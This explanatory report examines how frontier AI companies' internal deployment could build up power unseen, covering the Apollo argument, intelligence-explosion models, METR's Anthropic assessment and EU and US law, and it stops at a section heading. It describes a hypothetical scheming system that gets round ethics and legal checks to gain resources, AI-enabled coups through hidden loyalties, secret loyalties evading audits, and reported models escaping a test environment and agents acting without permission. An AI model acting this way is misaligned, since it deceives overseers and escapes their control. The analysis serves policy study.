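# Undetected power accumulation through internal deployment of frontier AI

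## How power could build up unseen inside an AI company

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, use those systems in-house before offering them to anyone else. Their staff use them to write code and run experiments, and delegate to them parts of the work of building the next system. Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment, the release of a system to the public or to private customers, often follows some months later, though a company may choose never to release a system.

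Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that internal deployment of frontier AI could let a company, a small group within it or an AI system gain outsized power before anyone outside noticed. Power accumulation here means a growing ability to get one's way in the economy or politics, beyond the reach of normal checks.

The warning makes three claims that are easy to confuse: progress inside the companies is speeding up, outsiders cannot see it, and it leads to greater power. Each could be true without the others. For example, a company might progress very fast in full view, or gain little from progress it made in secret.

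### How an internal system may differ from a released one

Stix and colleagues had little public evidence about what companies do with their internal systems, and they call much of their description speculative. They expect differences in safeguards, permissions, access and use.

Before releasing a model, a company usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and publishes a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. An internal system may have neither. Researchers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with all requests, including harmful ones. Safeguards also tend to make a model somewhat less capable, so staff have a reason to loosen them, and a company risks less of its reputation on a tool that no customer sees. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that testing a model just before release does nothing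 to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. Many companies have a frontier safety policy, which is a published set of rules for what precautions to take when a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Stix and colleagues want these policies to cover internal use explicitly.

Permissions matter more as the work becomes more ambitious. A system that helps train its successor needs large amounts of computing power and access to the company's code. Developers may also let it change that code without waiting for human review, since it can write code faster than people can read it. In the extreme case that Stix and colleagues consider, a system could read and alter its own weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or the mechanisms that oversee it.

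Privileged access is permission to use an internal AI system that is closed to outsiders and perhaps to most employees. A company might give it to all staff, to a few teams, or only to the chief executive and a handful of others. Giving fewer people access reduces the number who could misuse the system, but also the number who could notice misuse. Someone who controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, could tell the system to always act in that person's interest. Other AI systems may also use the system, or even be its only users.

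A company might use an internal system to answer occasional questions, take over part of a project or replace whole teams. The Apollo argument centres on automated AI research, where AI systems design, train or improve other AI systems.

### The argument in five premises

Stix and colleagues spread their case over several scenarios. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. **The best systems go to work inside the company first, and perhaps only there.** OpenAI had GPT-4 in internal use for six months before its release. A company called Safe Superintelligence plans a single product, a safe superintelligence, so the public may never see the systems that lead up to it. Selling access to a top system also hands it to competitors, and at some point a company may earn more by using the system than by licensing it. The internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a company's best internal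 model and its best released one at the same date, would then widen.

2. **These systems automate AI research.** Researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour that an AI company employs. If AI systems can do their work, each generation helps to build a better one, which does the work better still. When the loop runs at an increasing pace, the result is an intelligence explosion.

3. **The gains come from software.** Better algorithms, data and training methods get more out of the chips that a company already has. New data centres and large chip orders, which have so far tipped off outsiders to big advances, need not appear.

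4. **Outsiders see only released models.** They can test a product, but they cannot test a system that never leaves the building. Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, concedes that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. Even invited inspectors cannot pass on everything: Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

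5. **Someone turns the lead into power, and regulators, workers and rivals react too slowly.** Regulators write rules after the event, and they investigate at human speed. Employees lose their bargaining power when a company can manage without them. Rivals that still rely on human labour cannot match its output.

A weakness in the premise about software would undermine the claims about both speed and secrecy. If progress needs ever more chips, it slows to the pace at which a company can buy them, and the purchases reveal it.

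### Who would hold the power

A company is the most familiar candidate for accumulating power. It can make as many copies of an AI worker as its chips allow and run them day and night, while human workers tire and take years to train. Stix and colleagues imagine a few "superstar" firms that could outcompete human-staffed businesses in almost any sector. A company could also gain political power without intending to, if a government came to depend on its AI systems for intelligence analysis or military planning.

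In the second example, an executive and a few trusted researchers receive exclusive, unrestricted access to the company's next system. They may start with harmless aims and gradually abandon them, or they may intend from the start to use the system for their own benefit. Corporate wrongdoing normally requires many people and leaves a paper trail, but an AI system could do the work of those people.

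Stix and colleagues then discuss AI-enabled coups, drawing on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). A traditional coup needs many accomplices, any of whom may refuse or talk. With capable enough AI, a small group might manage without them. Stix and colleagues take four routes from that work. The plotters could exploit AI systems that obey illegal orders, either because their designers specified them badly or because someone gave them a hidden loyalty. They could use superior hacking ability to commandeer automated military systems. They could develop weapons in secret, or gradually convert an industrial lead into military force. They could also paralyse the defenders before resistance forms. On this account, the danger is greatest where the armed forces and security services have already built AI deep into their operations.

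In the remaining case, power builds up through scheming, though no human wants it to. Scheming is an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues describe a system given the broad task of improving AI research. It first cuts training costs to a third, and its developers reward it with harder problems, more compute and more freedom. Ethics reviews, legal checks and arguments among the staff then slow it down. Whenever it succeeds by getting round these obstacles or securing extra resources, training reinforces the habit. In the end it may seek resources and independence for their own sake, while its developers still see it as an unusually productive tool.

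This example relies on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which is that the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different final goals. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had observed scheming only in controlled settings, and Stix and colleagues describe its forms as incompetent. The example shows how an AI system could gain power without a human plot, but not how likely that is.

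### A year of progress in six months

To give a feel for the speed involved, Stix and colleagues offer a short calculation. They write algorithmic efficiency as

E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ

where E₀ is the efficiency at the start, t is the time in years and k is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. A threefold gain means that a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the training compute. They set k at 3, an estimate from 2024 that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also adopts. They then suppose that an internal system, put to work on research, raises k to 9. How long does the company now need for what used to be a year's progress? The answer is the t for which 9ᵗ = 3, and that is 0.5, or six months.

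The algebra is correct but does not match the description. Stix and colleagues say that the system triples the rate of progress, whereas their calculation triples the yearly factor. The rate of an exponential process is the logarithm of that factor. Since 9 is 3 squared, its logarithm is twice that of 3, so the rate only doubles. Tripling the rate would make k equal to 3³, or 27, and a year's progress would take four months.

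| Yearly factor k | Exponential rate (ln k) | Time for a year of the old progress | Lead after one year over a rival still at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 12 months | none |
| 9 | 2.20 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 27 | 3.30 | 4 months | 2 years |

The six-month figure also depends on the starting value. If the calculation had started at 6 and tripled to 18, a year's progress would take more than seven months.

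AP (2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a doubled rate is no longer a remote hypothesis. It is still some way short of an intelligence explosion, because k jumps once in the calculation and then stays constant, whereas an explosion requires k to keep rising as each system improves the next. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* guesses that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Those years include progress from both hardware and software, so each represents more progress than a year in the table.

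### Whether software can do it alone

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute. A company could run a million automated researchers and still have most of them waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this objection into a model and tried to measure the quantity on which it depends. Algorithms improve according to

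dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent φ determines whether ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A, and this creates the feedback.

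The outcome then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in F. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing compute, for example through better-chosen experiments. An explosion then requires φ + λ > 1, which earlier research had found possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ > 1, which would mean that human researchers alone could already set one off, and Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

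To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline model gave σ = 2.58, which implies that labour substitutes easily for compute. Their second model assumes that ideas must be tested near the size of the best current models, and that these tests take more compute as the models grow. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and gave σ = −0.10. A negative value has no meaning in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

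Neither estimate is well supported. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their work does show that the disagreement is about whether AI research can make do with small experiments.

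Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had considered the problem a few months earlier in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They concluded from past data that AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. They accepted that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments and that training each new generation could take months. But they argued that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could keep getting faster.

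The second model of Whitfill and Wu gives a reason to doubt this. An algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed for small research runs and full-scale training runs by the same proportion. If the company uses the freed compute to train a stronger model, its research compute still covers only the same number of tests near the new frontier. The loop could get past this limit if AI systems doing the research learned to predict large results from small runs better than people do. Whitfill and Wu leave out this possibility by holding that skill constant. More recent theory has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour and of compute for experiments, inference (running finished models) and training as factors that could slow the loop, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves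 training and experiment bottlenecks out of its model.

Much of what looks like past software progress may have depended on growing hardware, because some algorithms help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments on the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies current language models. At about 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of six. At 10¹⁷ the factor was 28, and an extrapolation to the scale at which the Transformer first appeared gives about 91. A company with a fixed stock of chips should therefore not expect the threefold yearly gain in the Apollo calculation to continue unchanged.

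The best evidence for the software premise is a set of internal figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to an account of his post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had tended to guess too high. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) use so much of it.

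The size of a training run is therefore a poor guide to a model's capability, but a company that races ahead probably still needs a great deal of hardware, which outsiders can see. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But to an outside observer, such growth looks much the same whether or not a feedback loop has started. Stix and colleagues' premise therefore holds in a weaker form: software progress can go unnoticed during a hardware build-up that everyone already expects.

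### From a better model to power

Suppose a company does pull two years ahead without anyone outside knowing. Its better model would not by itself give it power, because the company would still need other people to pay it, depend on it or obey it. Stix and colleagues argue that the speed and number of its AI workers would make this possible, but this is the weakest part of their case. They offer scenarios but no measurements, and when they suggest that the company could beat human firms in almost any sector, they say little about the factories, licences and long-standing customers those firms have.

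Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, study more extreme outcomes, including the permanent loss of human influence over the future, but their method applies here too. They break each path to disaster into steps and require a separate argument for each. In one path, people hand consequential decisions to AI, gradually lose their own ability to decide, and then lose any realistic means of taking those decisions back. Evidence for the first step is not evidence for the last, because people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent loss therefore has to explain why correction would fail.

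Slow regulators are a reason for concern about the Apollo scenarios, but they do not prove that correction would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and other institutions can restrain. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control, but safeguards that began with a wide margin may still remain adequate for a long time. A gap that never changes may also have been unsafe from the beginning. The formula helps organise the question but cannot answer it, because nobody has a common unit for the two quantities.

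How hard it would be to correct a build-up of power depends on who holds it. A company that takes over one market after another does so in public, so legislators and competition authorities can act if they are willing. A government that depends on a single supplier is in a worse position because it may be unable to find a replacement. Where the executive with a private system still needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, they can refuse, so the threat grows as governments automate those jobs. The research system is the hardest case for outsiders because the compute and permissions it gains already belong to the company, which gives customers and ministries no occasion to notice the change. Correction depends on its developers, who may see little need for it because they have good reason to be pleased with the system's work.

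## What measurements, experiments and surveys show

In April 2026 outsiders had almost no direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company seemed to claim that Mythos, its most capable line of models, had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what the figure meant or how carefully Anthropic had surveyed its employees. In May METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

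METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company, and its findings are the best public evidence of how fast a frontier developer is progressing.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It accepted no payment and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

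Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

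The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Drawing also on evidence they could not publish, most of the METR team settled on about twice the old rate, though they said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

| METR's estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Months needed for a former year of progress |
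|---|---|---|
| Low end of the overall judgement | 1.3 | 9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 9 |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 | 6 |
| High end of the overall judgement | 3 | 4 |

The six months in the third row match the hypothetical figure from Stix and colleagues, but that figure was for gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR measured points on an index of benchmark results, which larger training runs also raise. The index covers well-specified tasks with gradable answers. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with released models, finding that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

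Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which may also exaggerate the later increase. For the industry as a whole, though, progress was already fast during the baseline period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Progress has therefore nearly doubled in speed once before, for reasons that had little to do with automated research, and outsiders could measure the change from released models alone.

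Anyone who saw only the released models would have found the latest acceleration harder to establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that those models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after. In his view, the unreleased models' scores rule that out. A pseudonymous commenter who replotted METR's chart, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. On that reading, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration is a one-time gain.

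### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

An explosion requires AI itself to cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about the cause. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs of this ability.

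Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute, which runs the experiments, is a separate input. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. Tadepalli borrows a simple model:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

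Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles research compute to match. Progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain (in logarithms) and compute for the rest. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI labour. The disagreement is partly about how to credit the extra compute, since the company may have bought the chips only because AI had made them more useful. It still matters for secrecy, because outsiders can look for the hardware if the acceleration needs a matching increase in research compute.

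In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Discovering better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If those count equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra puts the required increase in labour today at roughly ten times.

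That is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa objects that personal speed is a poor guide to how fast a company's models improve, and Cotra's calculation shows how staff could speed up far more than model improvement does. Staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, so the agreement between ten and twelve is weak corroboration. If research compute grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, Cotra's starting requirement would also drop from 4–9 times to 2–3 times.

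### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could say where a redaction mattered and describe in general terms what was removed. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anyone trying to replace the assumed numbers in Stix and colleagues' calculation with real ones would need the estimates of algorithmic progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that largely on trust because the details are redacted.

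Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions malicious actors and commercial sensitivity. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also did not cover how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped a planned check of this midway through METR's work, although it has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute.

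METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which gives a rare view of what the public misses. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also said in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

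Anthropic's frontier safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it might imminently meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public version of the risk report was compatible with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold. Outsiders learned this about three months later, and only because Anthropic had given METR access.

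### The internal-public gap and the need for revenue

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and outsiders could learn of the delay only afterwards. METR's chart gives a more recent view because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Two of them, labelled Model 2 and Model 3 Early, share dates with released models, and dprkay reads their lead over those models as 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year, or nearly six weeks at the slower pace before October 2025.

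The real gap may be wider. Brinsa says that METR dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. If it dated released models the same way, the public received them later than the chart suggests. A general index can also understate a specialised model's lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts Model 2 only about a month ahead on AECI. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He presumes it is several releases ahead for internal purposes.

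These figures help test a common objection to the Apollo argument, that AI companies cannot afford to hoard their best models. They need revenue to pay for compute, and customers will go to a rival that sells something better. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A company that gave up such sales would soon struggle to match its competitors' spending on chips.

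The objection predicts a gap of a few weeks in general capability. It is weaker in a case like Model 2, because Anthropic could sell strong general models while keeping one that was better at the company's own research. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may have been too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors, and the last two reasons grow stronger as models improve. A company can also give its own staff much more computing power than any customer would buy. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at something like 10,000 times, so employees may be able to do far more than the public even with the same model. Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason to doubt that a company would keep everything to itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would keep a private advantage in AI research.

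### Safeguards and detection inside the companies

In October 2026 Fortune reported that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, attributes this claim to Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI, who had just published a paper on the intelligence explosion with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. The claim is not a finding of that paper, which Gioino says concerns a future risk. Chan made his remarks about missing safeguards at a press briefing and did not point to a specific case. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without some of their usual protections during particular security tests, which gives his remarks some independent support. However, these acknowledgements do not cover how the companies protect the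 systems their staff use every day.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have begun operating without permission on a small scale, but not in a way that would have been very hard to stop. A company may also be slow to notice what its own systems have done. In October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions by its models, including one incident from July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported a two-month delay in detecting and reporting that incident. If AI research is moving at twice its former speed, a two-month delay now covers four months of progress at the earlier pace.

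### Evidence about power

None of these assessments, company figures or incident reports documents a company, group or AI system using a secret lead to gain lasting influence over markets or governments. They do record faster research, withheld evidence and agents that overstepped their limits. The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a successfully concealed one would not appear in public sources.

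In one experiment, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors testing a model from the outside rarely detect that it is secretly loyal to one party, even when they know which party to suspect. This makes one of the routes described in the Apollo report harder to dismiss, but it is not evidence that anyone has taken that route.

Experts regard concentrated power as a serious danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause various levels of harm over the next five years, both if organisations and governments carried on as they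 were and if they adopted pragmatic mitigations. The experts also judged who was most vulnerable and who should be responsible.

Power centralisation ranked among the five most severe risks under business as usual. It was also one of five risks that the experts gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even with mitigations. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

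Those thresholds are far apart, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The experts were rating the centralisation of power in general, which includes power that a company gains openly by selling popular products. Their answers therefore support the concern that AI may centralise power, but do not measure how much of the danger comes from systems that the public never sees.

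## What current law requires companies to report about internal use

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent". But when they examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, they found that the word "deploy" could usually cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for automated AI research in their own frontier safety policies by the end of 2025.

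"Absent" was therefore too strong, although a company can rewrite its own policy, and a regulator can't rely much on a law that only might cover internal use. The claim is also now out of date, because California and New York enacted laws in late 2025 that explicitly mention internal use, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on AI models in August 2026. The open question is how much these laws allow authorities to find out.

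### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that nobody sells

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats models and systems separately. A model becomes a system when a developer adds components such as a user interface or tools. The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system into service, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives an internal coding agent to its European staff seems to fit this description, wherever the company is based.

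However, the duties that matter most for frontier developers, such as assessing systemic risks, apply to general-purpose models, and the Act's wording for these models is narrower. The Act covers a model once its provider places it on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service. A literal reader could conclude that an unreleased model is exempt.

Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, supports the opposite reading. It treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*). Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo report, argues that this covers most internal models of any importance, because a model needs tools, code access and computing power to do research.

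The recital also exempts "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* relies on this exemption to answer "Generally, no" when asked whether the Act applies to internal use. That may be right for an ordinary business, but it is hard to defend for a frontier developer. The recital's next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have systemic risk. A model that helps build a company's next product is also arguably essential to that product, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts such essential internal use as placing a model on the market. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle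 the question.

A company could instead invoke the research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general model that also helps the legal department fails the "sole purpose" test. A model built only to do AI research is a harder case, because the Act distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research without defining either. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance per year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research, but using chips more efficiently to train the next product would not.

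Pistillo sees weaknesses in this test. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. A new learning method may begin as basic science and later become central to the next commercial model.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending with internal deployment, just as it ends with public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read both exemptions in much the same way. It is hard to identify when an experimental model becomes a working tool, and a company that never plans to sell its model could argue that the model is still in development.

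A company might also avoid the Act by keeping a system away from its European staff, because it would then have a good argument that it has not put the system into service "in the Union". But the Act also covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU, and Pistillo thinks this could include research results that a company sends to its European staff.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. In September, Andrš (2026) used the incident in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* to argue that the EU AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Herbosch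 and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

### What the EU authorities receive

Companies can show they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code must give the authorities a detailed Model Report, with evaluation results and descriptions of capabilities, when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a system that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes and reports of any serious incidents.

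They trace this difference to product regulation, in which obligations begin when a product enters the market. If the integration rule in Recital 97 also triggered the Model Report, companies would have to submit one for most of their internal systems, but whether it does depends on the same unsettled reading of the Act. When a company does release a model, its report must describe how it has used that model internally, including to develop other models. The authorities may therefore learn about internal use only after it has had its effects.

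Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A market ban doesn't deter a developer that doesn't want to sell its model, so the fine matters more for internal systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes amendments that took effect a week before these powers did and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The amendments left both research exemptions unchanged.

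### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, deal with internal use more directly. Both require large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must review their assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can decide when experimentation counts as extensive use. Both laws also require confidential summaries of these assessments.

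Kwon and Casper compared the two laws in January 2026:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months | Every three months |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents | None |
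| Registration of developers | None | Every two years |

California's three-month interval is only a default. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. The incident deadlines also don't help while a company has not noticed what its models have done, as Anthropic's two-month delay illustrates.

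The public sees very little of this information. A California Legislature analysis records that lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure rules. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic was spending $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Office of Emergency Services writes an anonymised annual report on incidents, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The office may also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's.

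The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system that does not comply, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use a powerful system internally for years without triggering the ban.

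### Changing systems and uninformed regulators

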